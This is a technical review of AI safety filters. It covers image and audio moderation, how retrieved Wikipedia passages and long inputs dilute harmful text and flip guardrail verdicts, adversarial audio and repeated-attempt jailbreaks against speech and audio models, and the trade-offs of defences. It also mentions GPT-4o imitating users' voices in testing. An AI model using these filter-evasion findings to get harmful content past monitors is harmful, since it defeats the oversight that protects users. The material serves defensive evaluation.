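Using the image directly also seems to work better in Zhao's privacy test, but by less than the main scores suggest. A detector that took the screenshot as input scored 0.753 in mean average precision, while the best text-based method scored 0.357. This measure resembles PR-AUC but also requires the filter to mark the right area. However, the higher score includes product photographs and unfinished forms, which the text-based test left out. On text in completed pages alone, the image-based detector scored 0.471. It had also trained on similar synthetic pages, unlike the language model in the text-based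 methods.

Filters that take images as input can raise false alarms even when no recogniser is involved. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced images with blank ones and text with meaningless placeholders, so that nothing harmful remained. Some filters still classified these inputs as unsafe. Speech recognisers can make a similar error when they output words during silence.

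### Adding extracted text to the picture

An operator can also give the filter both the picture and the recognised text. Anaissi and colleagues argue that a separate recogniser is still worth having, especially for distorted or unusual fonts. The recogniser also leaves a record of the text, which helps people find which part of the system made a mistake. But they didn't compare their filter with a version that had no recogniser.

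Two other studies did test models with and without extracted text. *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection* (Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) tested several open models that can take images on four meme collections. Adding the text raised IDEFICS's average macro F1 from 43 to 52 and that of a small version of LLaVA-1.5 from 35 to 41, but slightly lowered that of a larger version, from 55 to 54. When the prompt also defined the kind of harm to look for, adding the text raised the small version's score from 46 to 57 and the larger version's from 58 to 62.

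Van and Wu (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, found that stronger models may not benefit from extracted text. On 2,000 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, extracted text raised the accuracy of LLaVA from 62.2% to 64.2% and of Google's Gemini Pro Vision from 70.7% to 71.4%. It lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 76.9% to 72.9%.

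GPT-4o ranked hateful memes above harmless ones about equally well without the text (a score of 76.3) and with it (75.6). The text may therefore have changed how readily the model called a meme hateful, without making it much worse at telling the two apart. If so, adjusting the threshold could recover most of the loss. All these models are now old, and newer ones may gain even less from a separate recogniser.

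The value of the extra step also depends on what people post. On all 1,054 images in the KidsNanny test, adding text recognition and the language model to the picture-only stage reduced the false negative rate from 11.0% to 10.7% and the false positive rate from 36% to 33%. The full system caught two more unsafe images and raised ten fewer false alarms, but it added about a tenth of a second of processing per image. The extra step would probably make little difference on a service that mostly receives photographs, but it could help much more on one full of memes and screenshots.

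## How do retrieved documents change a filter's verdict?

Retrieved documents leave the user's question unchanged, but they can affect the verdict of a filter that reads the full prompt. This can happen to input filters, which check the prompt before the main model answers, and to output filters, which check the answer. Output filters usually read the prompt too, because an answer like "about two spoonfuls" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. The most detailed study of this effect on both kinds of filter is *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, by Yining She and colleagues.

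### Counting changed verdicts

The researchers ran each filter twice on the same item, once with retrieved documents and once without, and counted a flip whenever the verdicts differed.

flip rate = items whose verdict changes ÷ all items

This measure is easy to compute because it needs no correct labels, but it doesn't show whether the documents made the filter better or worse. Where the correct label was available, the researchers split the flips into positive flips (wrong without documents, right with them) and negative flips (right without documents, wrong with them).

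Here is an invented example with 1,000 harmful questions.

| | Flagged with documents | Let through with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged without documents | 720 | 80 (new mistakes) |
| Let through without documents | 30 (corrections) | 170 |

The flip rate is 110 in 1,000, or 11%, and 73% of the flips are new mistakes. The false negative rate (FNR) rises from 20% to 25%, because the 30 corrections offset part of the damage. When every question is harmful, the rise is:

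rise in FNR = flip rate × (share of flips that are new mistakes − share that are corrections)

A flip rate is therefore not an error rate. A filter that flagged nothing at all would have a flip rate of zero.

### Five filters with and without Wikipedia

She et al. collected 6,795 harmful questions and requests from seven public test sets. For each one, they retrieved five passages of at least 1,000 characters each from English Wikipedia, using a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The prompt put the passages first and the question or request last.

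Three of the filters were generations of Llama Guard, which Meta built as a safety filter. The other two were the smaller and larger versions of GPT-oss, OpenAI's general-purpose open model, which the researchers instructed to act as a filter.

| | Input filters | Output filters |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 6,795 questions | 54,179 answers |
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five filters | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
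| Flips that were new mistakes | 72% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |

For input filters, the documents raised the FNR by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of that increase. It flipped its verdict on 24% of the questions, and about 90% of those flips were new mistakes, which implies that its FNR rose by about 19 points. The average rise for the other four filters is then only about 4 points.

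For the output test, eight language models answered the questions with the five passages in their prompts. Each filter then judged the same answer twice, once with only the question and once with the full prompt. The answers had no safety labels, so the researchers checked 30 changed verdicts per filter by hand. The change was a new mistake in 80% of the sample for Llama Guard 4 and 33% for Llama Guard 3, so the documents corrected more of Llama Guard 3's sampled verdicts than they made wrong.

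Some of the new mistakes were false alarms rather than missed harms. Adding 50 flips on answers to harmless questions brought the sample to 200 flips, of which 127 were new mistakes. Only 107 of the 200 flips went from unsafe to safe, so at least 20 of the new mistakes must have gone from safe to unsafe.

A filter that is stable when checking inputs may be unstable when checking outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable input filter but the least stable output filter. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input filter but the most stable of the three Llama Guards as an output filter. Results also depended on which model had written the answers, and this effect differed between filters.

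### Which documents cause the changes

A single retrieved passage was enough to cause most of the verdict flips, and using up to ten added few more. She et al. conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause.

However, in two filters, flips were much more likely to be new mistakes when there were more passages. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips were new mistakes, so corrections almost cancelled them out. With ten passages, 95% were new mistakes. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50% to 75%. An operator who looked only at the flip rate could miss much of the harm from adding documents.

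The relevance of the retrieved passages had a mixed effect. When the researchers replaced them with random passages, Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models flipped their verdicts less often as input filters, while Llama Guard 4 flipped more often and Llama Guard 2 slightly more often. Four of the five output filters flipped less often with random passages, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

Switching from a retriever that matches words to one that compares vectors reduced verdict flips in all five input filters and four of the five output filters, but many remained.

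### Harmless questions

The main test can't measure false positives on questions, because every question in it is harmful. She and colleagues therefore repeated it with 1,569 harmless questions from two collections designed to catch overcautious systems. Adding documents changed the input filters' verdicts on about 14% of these questions. A third of those changes were new mistakes and the rest were corrections, so the documents reduced the false positive rate (FPR) overall.

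The two tests together suggest that Wikipedia passages push verdicts towards "safe" whatever the question is. According to the paper, this may be because filters associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or because they default to "safe" when the input is complicated. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Adding documents reduces false alarms and increases misses, as raising the filter's threshold would. But a higher threshold can only change verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe", and a third of the flips on harmless questions went from "safe" to "unsafe". Using a lower threshold for prompts that contain documents would probably recover some of the lost recall, but not all of it.

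The 14% figure probably overstates the effect on everyday questions, since these questions were chosen for being easy to misjudge.

### Two remedies with small gains

One remedy, letting the filter reason for longer before answering, reduced the flip rate of GPT-oss-120B by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 points on answers. In about a fifth of cases, the smaller GPT-oss model used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict, so She and colleagues left it out.

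The other remedy was to tell the filter to ignore any retrieved passages in the input. Flips fell for three of the five input filters and all five output filters. But new mistakes made up a larger share of the remaining flips for four of the five input filters, which can cancel the benefit. For example, if a filter's flip rate falls from 10% to 9% while the share of new mistakes rises from 70% to 80%, the formula above gives an increase in FNR of 5.4 points from the documents, instead of 4.

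### Noise, useful context and bare questions

Some verdicts would change even without retrieved documents. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) added only blank space to the inputs of filters that check the actions of AI agents, and up to about 5% of the verdicts changed. They subtracted this placebo effect from their other results. *Style Over Substance* (2026), a study of models that grade answers for safety, estimates the noise by judging the same unchanged answer three times. It also counts changes only among verdicts that were initially correct, so every change counted is a new mistake.

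She et al. made no such correction, so noise could account for most of the 3% flip rate of their most stable input filter, but not for most of Llama Guard 4's 24%. Noise should also produce about as many newly correct verdicts as newly wrong ones, so the 72% share points to a real effect.

Sometimes an operator wants a verdict to flip. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including three specialised safety judges, on 194 prompts containing recent slang or references to recent events. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, while adding an explanation from a different prompt caused no notable drop. These explanations were much shorter than five Wikipedia passages, and the F1 score can stay steady when flips cancel out. Still, the result shows that added text doesn't always make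 a filter's verdicts worse, and that a filter with a flip rate of zero couldn't use helpful context to correct its verdicts.

The findings for input filters apply only to those that read the full prompt. Developers can instead have the filter check the user's input without the search results, as AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes. The study does not cover documents planted to mislead the main model, a separate risk that *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses.

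### Longer texts and more filters

A larger study, *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), found a much bigger loss of recall. It tested 13 safety filters, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. It placed a short harmful or harmless text among Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. With the strict settings, average recall on the harmful texts fell from 76% to 25%. The table shows recall for five of the filters.

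| Filter | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | under 1% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-oss-safeguard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |

The share of harmless texts that the filters passed fell by only about 1 percentage point on average, but it rose in 11 of the 15 filter settings. This rise is the same drift towards "safe" that She and colleagues found. The four filters that got worse on harmless texts were the ones that often failed to give a verdict in the required format, which the researchers counted as a mistake.

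Five Wikipedia passages probably come to about a thousand words. At that length, Llama Guard 3 had already lost 28 points of recall in the *LongGuard* test, far more than the results of She and colleagues suggest. The position of the harmful text may explain part of the difference. She and colleagues always put the question at the end, after a label. In the *LongGuard* test, Chen, Wu and Hu also put the harmful text at the beginning and in the middle, and filters missed it more often in the middle.

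Chen, Wu and Hu also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text to separate the effect of length from that of the surrounding text. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, meaning the harmful text made up a smaller share of the input.

Dilution may also explain why adding a single passage caused most of the flips in the earlier study. A 15-word question makes up all of a prompt with no passages, but only about 8% of a prompt with one 170-word passage. Adding four more passages has a much smaller effect, lowering the question's share from about 8% to about 2%.

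The internal workings of six filters fit this account. Language models give each part of the input a weight, called attention, when they produce an output. The harmful text's share of attention on the longest inputs was between a fifth and a third of its share on the shortest. When the researchers hid the surrounding passages from the filters on long inputs, recall rose from 48% to 70%.

The two studies mostly agree on how relevance affects individual filters. In both, random passages were worse for Llama Guard 4 than passages on the same topic as the harmful text, and better for the GPT-oss family. Only Llama Guard 3 clearly differs between the studies. They seem to disagree about relevance overall because same-topic passages hurt recall slightly less than random ones in *LongGuard*.

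### Checking a long input in pieces

Chen, Wu and Hu also tried cutting the input into pieces, running the filter on each one and flagging the whole input if the filter judged any piece unsafe. With 256-word pieces, the average F1 score of six filters on the longest inputs rose from 40 to 78 out of 100. There was no gain on inputs of 256 words.

This rule gives the filter many more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes are unrelated, it will flag about 4% of harmless four-piece inputs and 72% of harmless 128-piece inputs. The *LongGuard* test probably understates this problem, because the researchers removed every Wikipedia passage that at least one of a group of filters marked unsafe. Real retrieved documents would include such passages.

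An earlier experiment shows a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three small general-purpose models to pick out the harmful sentences from a list. The models found more of them when they judged each sentence separately, but also flagged far too many harmless ones. Shorter lists could improve precision.

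Length can also make a filter less accurate when harmful content runs through the whole text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied a filter that compares each input with 100 labelled examples. One part of the filter does this using a language model's internal signals. Given only short examples, that part ranked a harmful short input above a harmless one 74% of the time. For inputs over 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), this fell to 55%, barely better than guessing. Changing the filter's threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change how inputs are ranked. Adding longer examples raised the figure to 72%, and scoring the text at regular intervals raised it to 83%.

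### When the surrounding text looks dangerous

Harmless passages tend to make filters more lenient, but suspicious ones can make them stricter. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a filter that checks each action an AI agent proposes, and examines 307 of the filter's false alarms. In about a quarter of them, the context contained something suspicious that the agent had handled safely. Main models can react similarly. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B refused harmless questions about twice as often when some of the retrieved passages were harmful.

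Filters for agents can also change their verdicts when only the format of an action changes. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote the same actions as shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. On one set of tasks, this raised the FPR of four specialised filters by 21 to 47 percentage points. StepGuard and two large general-purpose models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, hardly changed. A short program that converted the commands back to their original format removed the effect.

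### More harmful answers to catch

Retrieval can make an output filter's job harder even if the filter's miss rate stays the same, because the retrieved documents also change what the main model writes. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer. The table shows how often two of the models gave the correct harmful information.

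| Documents in the prompt | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 6% |
| Random | 2% | 0.3% |
| On the topic, without the answer | 17% | 4% |
| Including the answer | 83% | 41% |

Random documents made the answers safest, partly because the models replied that the documents didn't contain the information. Such a reply is different from refusing because a request is dangerous, and the protection disappears when the retriever finds a page that contains the information.

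Suppose an output filter misses 20% of Qwen's harmful answers with or without documents. Across the 346 questions, about 11 harmful answers would get past it without retrieval, and about 57 when the documents include the answer.

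## What changes when audio is altered on purpose?

The average error rate under ordinary noise is a poor guide to how a filter will cope with audio altered on purpose. Traffic or a bad phone line garbles some clips regardless of what they contain, so an operator can measure how often this happens over many clips and expect a similar rate next month. An attacker instead looks for the rare change that causes an error. By 2018, researchers had shown that altered audio can make a speech recogniser output text of the attacker's choosing.

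### Random noise and chosen noise

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) compared random noise with noise chosen to make a particular recogniser fail, using 1,000 audiobook recordings. Both kinds of noise had to stay under the same size limit. The table shows the word error rates (WERs) of small versions of two recognisers.

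| Size limit | Whisper, random noise | Whisper, chosen noise | wav2vec 2.0, random noise | wav2vec 2.0, chosen noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5.3% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Low | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Medium | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| High | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

Random noise of this size hardly affects Whisper, so an operator who tested only with it would miss the effect of deliberately crafted noise. The two kinds reduced measured sound quality by similar amounts, so loudness doesn't explain the difference. However, the test assumed an attacker with full access to the recogniser's internal workings, which outsiders don't usually have for a commercial service.

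An average miss rate can also understate the risk when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter misses 2% of altered clips, and the attacker submits 32 altered versions of the same message. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 48%.

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer spoken requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 8.1% of unaltered harmful requests. Across 20 single alterations, that rate fell by an average of about one percentage point. But 49.4% of requests got a harmful answer in at least one of 32 altered versions. For GPT-4o's audio model, the same measure gave 8.4%, up from 0.8% for unaltered requests. Part of the increase may come from having more attempts, since a model can answer the same request differently each time.

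### How well do filters catch altered speech?

In 2024, OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o became less safe when audio was poor quality or had background noise or echoes. It saw similar drops when people interrupted the model, intentionally or not, but gave no figures. In its main safety test, 95% of the model's answers to text were safe, compared with 93% of its answers to audio. The audio came from synthetic voices, and OpenAI acknowledged that such tests may miss the effects of background noise and people talking over each other.

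Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, measured how altering audio affects five commercial filters. They took toxic clips that the services had flagged, altered them, and submitted them again. Annotators rated a sample of the altered clips 4.91 out of 5 for toxicity on average, so the alterations had not made them harmless.

| Service | Language tested | Altered clips missed, on average |
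|---|---|---|
| Nextdata | Chinese | 17% |
| AssemblyAI | English | 18% |
| Baidu | Chinese | 35% |
| Gladia | English | 39% |
| Tencent | Chinese | 51% |

The services were tested on different clips and kinds of harm, so the results don't rank them fairly. The averages also depend on which alterations the researchers included. Gladia missed none of the sexual clips altered in one way and 97% of those altered in another. An attacker who discovered this could use the second alteration and get almost all such clips past the filter, compared with the average of 39%.

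Kang and colleagues tested their transcript classifier TextGuard and five general audio models on two sets of adversarial audio. The table shows how often each judged the content correctly.

| Model | AdvWave | Jailbreak-AudioBench |
|---|---|---|
| TextGuard | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-Audio | 99% | 90% |
| Gemma 3n | 83% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 80% | 62% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 32% | 66% |

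These scores don't measure false positives. *AdvWave* (2024) uses 520 spoken requests, all asking for instructions on unethical or illegal activities. Cheng and colleagues built their set from 4,700 harmful queries and list no harmless ones. Accuracy on these sets is therefore just recall, and a filter that flagged every clip would score 100%.

TextGuard and Gemini 3 evidently don't flag everything, since both did well on the main speech clips in AudioSafetyBench, half of which are harmless. But those clips were not adversarial, so the two systems' false positive rates on harmless altered speech are unknown.

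The lowest score in the table, 32% for Audio Flamingo 3 on the content of the AdvWave clips, is doubtful. Kang and colleagues also report that the model got both the speaker and the content right on 78% of those clips, and the two figures cannot both be correct.

Even the perfect scores are limited evidence of robustness. *AdvWave* tested its attacks on four models that answer spoken requests, not on safety filters, so TextGuard and Gemini 3 caught audio aimed at other systems. Attacks aimed directly at them might get through more often. Kang and colleagues also do not report scores for the unaltered requests, so it is unclear how much difference the alterations made.

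### What does a separate recogniser contribute?

In OpenAI's system, GPT-4o processes audio directly, while the moderation classifier checks a transcript produced by a speech recogniser. This separation could help because audio altered to mislead one model may not mislead another. If GPT-4o misinterpreted an altered recording but the recogniser transcribed it correctly, the classifier could still catch the harmful request.

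TextGuard's result on AdvWave is consistent with this, since the filter worked from Whisper transcripts and still caught every request. The evidence is indirect because nobody compared TextGuard with a filter that used the same recogniser as the targeted model. Prescott and colleagues tuned their noise separately for each recogniser and did not report whether noise made for one also misled the other.

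Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested a separate recogniser more directly, but as a preprocessing step rather than as part of a filter. They put Whisper large-v3 in front of Qwen2-Audio, a model that answers spoken requests, and tried three collections of attacks. Unsafe answers fell from 42% to 3% on one collection, barely changed on another (12.6% to 12.2%), and rose from 17% to 31% on the third. Refusals of harmless requests increased by only 1.4 percentage points.

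Liao and colleagues do not explain the differences. A transcript removes anything in the sound that misled the model, but it keeps any misleading wording. It may also make a harmful request easier for the model to understand. A separate recogniser can therefore help a great deal against some attacks, but it isn't a general defence.

Separation also creates a new problem, because altered audio can mislead the recogniser but not the main model. The filter then checks different words from those the model responds to. None of these studies measured how often this happens. OpenAI also checks a transcript of GPT-4o's spoken answer, so its classifier may catch harm there that it missed in the request.

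Some defences treat differences between transcripts as a possible sign of tampering. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes one that compares the output of several recognisers and another that compares the transcript of a whole recording with transcripts of its parts. Recognisers also produce different transcripts of accented speech, rare words and noisy recordings, so blocking every recording with a mismatch would probably cause many false alarms. If the recognisers all make the same mistake, comparing their output won't reveal it.

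### What do defences cost?

Most published defences reduce harmful answers partly by refusing more harmless requests. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences on ten open models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. The defences were VoiceSHIELD, an audio-based filter placed before the model, and a prompt that told the model to be careful.

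| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, on average | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| VoiceSHIELD | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 6.4% | 46.1% |

VoiceSHIELD made the system refuse about one in six of the harmless requests that the models would otherwise have answered, compared with about one in three for the defensive prompt.

Refusals of harmless requests matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks like those in the study. At the measured rates, VoiceSHIELD would prevent about 8 successful attacks and refuse about 13,600 additional harmless requests. The harmless requests in the test may be harder to judge than everyday ones, so the actual number of additional refusals could be lower.

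VoiceSHIELD also has a weakness that the average does not show. It cut the success rate of one kind of wording-based attack from 17.6% to 0.4%. But when attackers could make many attempts, varying how the request sounded, their success rate fell only from 45.8% to 44.1%.

An operator can instead retrain the filter on altered clips. Wang and colleagues did this with Roblox's audio-based filter and tested the retrained filter on 300 altered clips of each kind. The counts below are calculated from their reported rates.

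| Altered clips | Wrong before retraining | Wrong after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 171 of 300 (57%) | 22 of 300 (7%) |
| Sexual content | 183 of 300 (61%) | 18 of 300 (6%) |
| Harmless speech | 4 of 300 (1%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |

After retraining on altered clips, the filter missed far fewer harmful clips, but its false alarms tripled. The improvement was uneven, and for one alteration the filter still missed 40% of the insults. The training and test clips used the same kinds of alteration, so the results don't show how well the filter would handle a new kind.

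Research on detecting synthetic voices found a similar trade-off. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. Training on worst-case alterations cut this rate from 14.0% to 6.9% on attacked clips but raised it by 1.1 to 3.8 percentage points on clean ones. Averaged over both kinds of clips, the rate showed no clear improvement.

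Other defences work inside the main model. AEGIS, proposed by Liao and colleagues, checks the model's internal signals for signs of a harmful request and pushes the model towards refusing only when it finds them. Across six models and three collections of attacks, it cut unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%. When the researchers left the tested collection out of the training data, the rate was 2.6%, which is probably a better guide to performance against unfamiliar attacks.

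AEGIS increased refusals of harmless requests by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Intervening selectively limited this increase. On Qwen2-Audio, the increase was 5.3 points for the selective version and 21.9 points for a version that intervened on every request.

Two earlier defences looked promising in their own papers. *ALMGuard* (2025) reports cutting the average success rate of attacks to 4.6% across four models, with little loss of usefulness. *SARSteer* (2025) reports cutting harmful answers from 24.4% to 6.0% on audio with deliberately chosen noise. The undefended model gave harmful answers to 51.6% of the clean recordings, so the noise alone had already lowered the rate, probably by making the requests harder to understand.

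Liao and colleagues compared these defences on Qwen2-Audio. The middle columns show the share of unsafe answers on each collection of attacks.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 points |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | +12.0 points |
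| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 points |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 points |

ALMGuard brought no benefit in this comparison. SARSteer improved safety, but it made Qwen2-Audio refuse about 78% of the harmless requests, up from 37% without a defence. AEGIS's developers ran the comparison on only one model, so it doesn't settle which defence is best. It shows that a defence that does well against one set of attacks may not do well against another.

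Liao and colleagues did not test AEGIS against attackers who knew about it and adapted. Prescott and colleagues show why such a test matters. They passed altered recordings through neural audio codecs, which compress and rebuild sound, before sending them to the recogniser. Compression is meant to discard the fine detail that causes the errors. At the low noise limit in the first table, this cut Whisper's WER from 38.5% to between 8.9% and 11.1%.

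Ordinary compression was less effective and could increase errors. MP3 compression cut Whisper's word error rate to 19.6% but raised wav2vec 2.0's from 10.1% to 17.5%, probably because it damaged the speech more than it weakened the attack.

The neural codecs also did well in a standard test against an attacker who took the defence into account. At the medium noise limit, Whisper's WER stayed at about 7%. But Prescott and colleagues found that this test used a weak attack. A stronger attack raised the error rate substantially, and the compression settings that had looked best lost most of their advantage.

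## Should the filter sit before, after or across the components?

When somebody asks a voice assistant a harmful question, the operator could apply a safety filter to the recording, the transcript or the assistant's answer. The operator could also filter across these components, either by giving one filter several of these signals or by combining the results of several filters.

| Position | Errors it avoids | Errors it inherits | Delay |
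|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input (sound, picture or typed question) | Misrecognised words, effects of retrieved text | Noise and poor recordings | The filter's own processing time |
| Text between components | Few | All recognition errors, effects of retrieved text | Small if the product needs the text anyway |
| Final output | Errors in the user's transcript, if the answer alone shows the harm | The main model's misunderstandings, errors in the transcript of the answer | Either the answer waits or the user may receive part of it unchecked |
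| Across | Errors that affect only one signal | Errors that affect every signal | The slowest filter if they run side by side, the sum if they run in turn |

Most of these entries follow from the design of the chains, not from experiments that moved the same filter from one position to another.

### On the raw input

Roblox put its voice chat filter on the raw sound. Players talk to each other, so there is no AI answer for a later filter to check. The company designed the filter for up to 15 seconds of speech at a time, because about three-quarters of the things players say are shorter than that. Roblox warns that the third version may be less accurate on longer recordings. The software drops anything after 30 seconds, so developers have to split long recordings first.

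Even this filter has an upstream component, a speech detector that runs first so that the filter scores only the parts that contain speech. The detector reduced the filter's workload by about 10% and helped most with noisy microphones. But if the detector discards a whispered threat, as happened in some dictation apps, the filter never receives it.

Delay matters less at Roblox because the filter doesn't block speech. It sends its classifications to another model, which selects a consequence, starting with a warning. After the first rollout, reports of severe voice abuse fell by 15.3% and violations per minute of speech fell by 11.4%. Roblox later reported that abuse reports per hour of speech in the United States had fallen by more than half. The company does not describe a comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. Still, the figures suggest that a filter can reduce abuse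 even if other players hear the violations it catches.

In a product with retrieval, the raw input is the user's question without any documents. Developers can check it before the search starts, according to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*. They can also check it later by tagging the user's words inside the full prompt. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, the filter checks only the tagged text, or the whole prompt if nothing is tagged.

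This prevents retrieved text from changing the filter's verdict on the question, but it leaves harmful documents unchecked. AWS recommends it for search results from trusted sources. That is reasonable for a company's own manuals but much riskier for pages from the open web.

### On the text between components

A filter on the transcript is exposed to every mistake in it, but it can be very fast. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a text filter that converts a prompt into a vector and classifies it with a small model. One version averaged 53 milliseconds per prompt.

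This position is harder to use when the main model takes sound as input, because the model doesn't need to wait for a transcript. OpenAI's developer guide *Building Voice Agents* warns that the transcript of the user's latest words can arrive after the model has started to reply, and that it is only a rough guide to how the model interpreted the sound. A filter that reads the transcript may therefore decide late and judge different words from the ones the model is answering.

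Developers can solve the timing problem by turning off automatic replies and starting each reply only after the check. For a better transcript, OpenAI suggests having the voice model itself transcribe the user's speech in a separate pass. This may bring the transcript closer to what the model understood, but it requires running the model again. It also means the filter no longer uses a separate recogniser, which may not make the same mistakes as the voice model.

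Operators also need to know which steps a built-in filter covers. Microsoft's Azure service runs several classifiers on the prompts and answers of language models, but not on the input and output of audio models such as Whisper. A Whisper transcript from Azure stays unfiltered until the developer sends it to a language model or a separate filter.

### On the answer

A filter on the answer can catch harm even if the recogniser garbled the question. Suppose a user asks how to make an illegal drug and the recogniser gets the drug's name wrong. A voice model that identified the name correctly from the audio may repeat it in the answer, where an output filter can find it. The answer should also be easier to transcribe than the question, because synthetic speech is clear and has no background noise.

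But an output filter that also reads the prompt is exposed to any recognition errors in the prompt, and retrieved documents may change its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* found that a filter that is stable on questions can still be unstable on answers.

### The filters around GPT-4o and GPT-Live

OpenAI's voice products place filters at several points at once. In GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, a text classifier read transcripts of both sides of the conversation. It blocked the model's output for certain high-severity categories and when the user's speech contained erotic or violent language. The company also adapted some text filters to detect copyrighted material in audio conversations and built others to block music.

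GPT-4o was supposed to use only a few preset voices, but in rare cases during testing it imitated the user's. A transcript can't reveal this, because the words are the same in any voice. A separate classifier checked the audio while the model was speaking and ended the conversation if the voice didn't match. In internal tests it caught every meaningful deviation, with a precision of 96% in English and 95% in other languages.

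About one in twenty of the classifier's alarms in those tests was false. The proportion was probably higher in real use, because the model rarely strayed from its preset voices. OpenAI also acknowledged that its moderation could be too strict in languages other than English and may have disconnected more conversations than necessary. The classifier's precision was almost the same in English and in other languages, so it doesn't explain the extra strictness.

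GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, makes it harder to decide when to run a check. It can listen and speak at the same time, so there may be no clear gap between a question and its answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation.

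This range of responses should make false alarms less serious, because steering a harmless conversation is less disruptive than ending it. An operator could then use a lower threshold for mild responses and catch more harm. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it does this, whether the checks use sound or transcripts, or how often they are wrong.

GPT-Live can also pass difficult work to another OpenAI model, whose safeguards then apply to that work. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI has added automated monitors that can interrupt and end the call.

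OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) explains that when other companies build voice products on its models, OpenAI runs classifiers on the sessions and can halt some conversations, while developers can add their own filters. Two organisations may therefore filter the same conversation under different policies.

### How Amazon arranges its filters

Amazon's Bedrock service normally checks both the input and the model's answer, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. It first checks the input against the developer's policies. If the input fails, the service returns a prepared message and discards the model's output. If the input passes, the service checks the answer and can replace it with a prepared message or mask private information in it.

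For its voice model Nova Sonic, Amazon also reports moderation of both input and output, but gives little detail about how it works.

Another Amazon product, described in AWS's *Detecting toxic speech*, uses both the words of a recording and its tone and pitch in one filter. It divides the speech at natural pauses and scores each segment for seven kinds of toxicity, including threats and hate speech. It accepts only US English. Because it processes recordings in batches, it can help moderators review past conversations but can't interrupt a live one.

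### How long can a conversation wait?

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's average response time as 320 milliseconds, similar to a person's in conversation, but users waited longer in practice. Amazon cites independent tests from March 2025 that measured the time from the end of a spoken question to the first sound of the reply. The average was 1.09 seconds for Nova Sonic and 1.18 seconds for GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. Newer models may respond faster.

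A check that must finish before the reply starts adds to this wait. The table compares four published times with Nova Sonic's 1.09 seconds, but the comparison is rough because the hardware differed.

| Check | Time | Increase in the wait |
|---|---|---|
| *Reflex-Guard*, with the text already available | 0.05 seconds | 5% |
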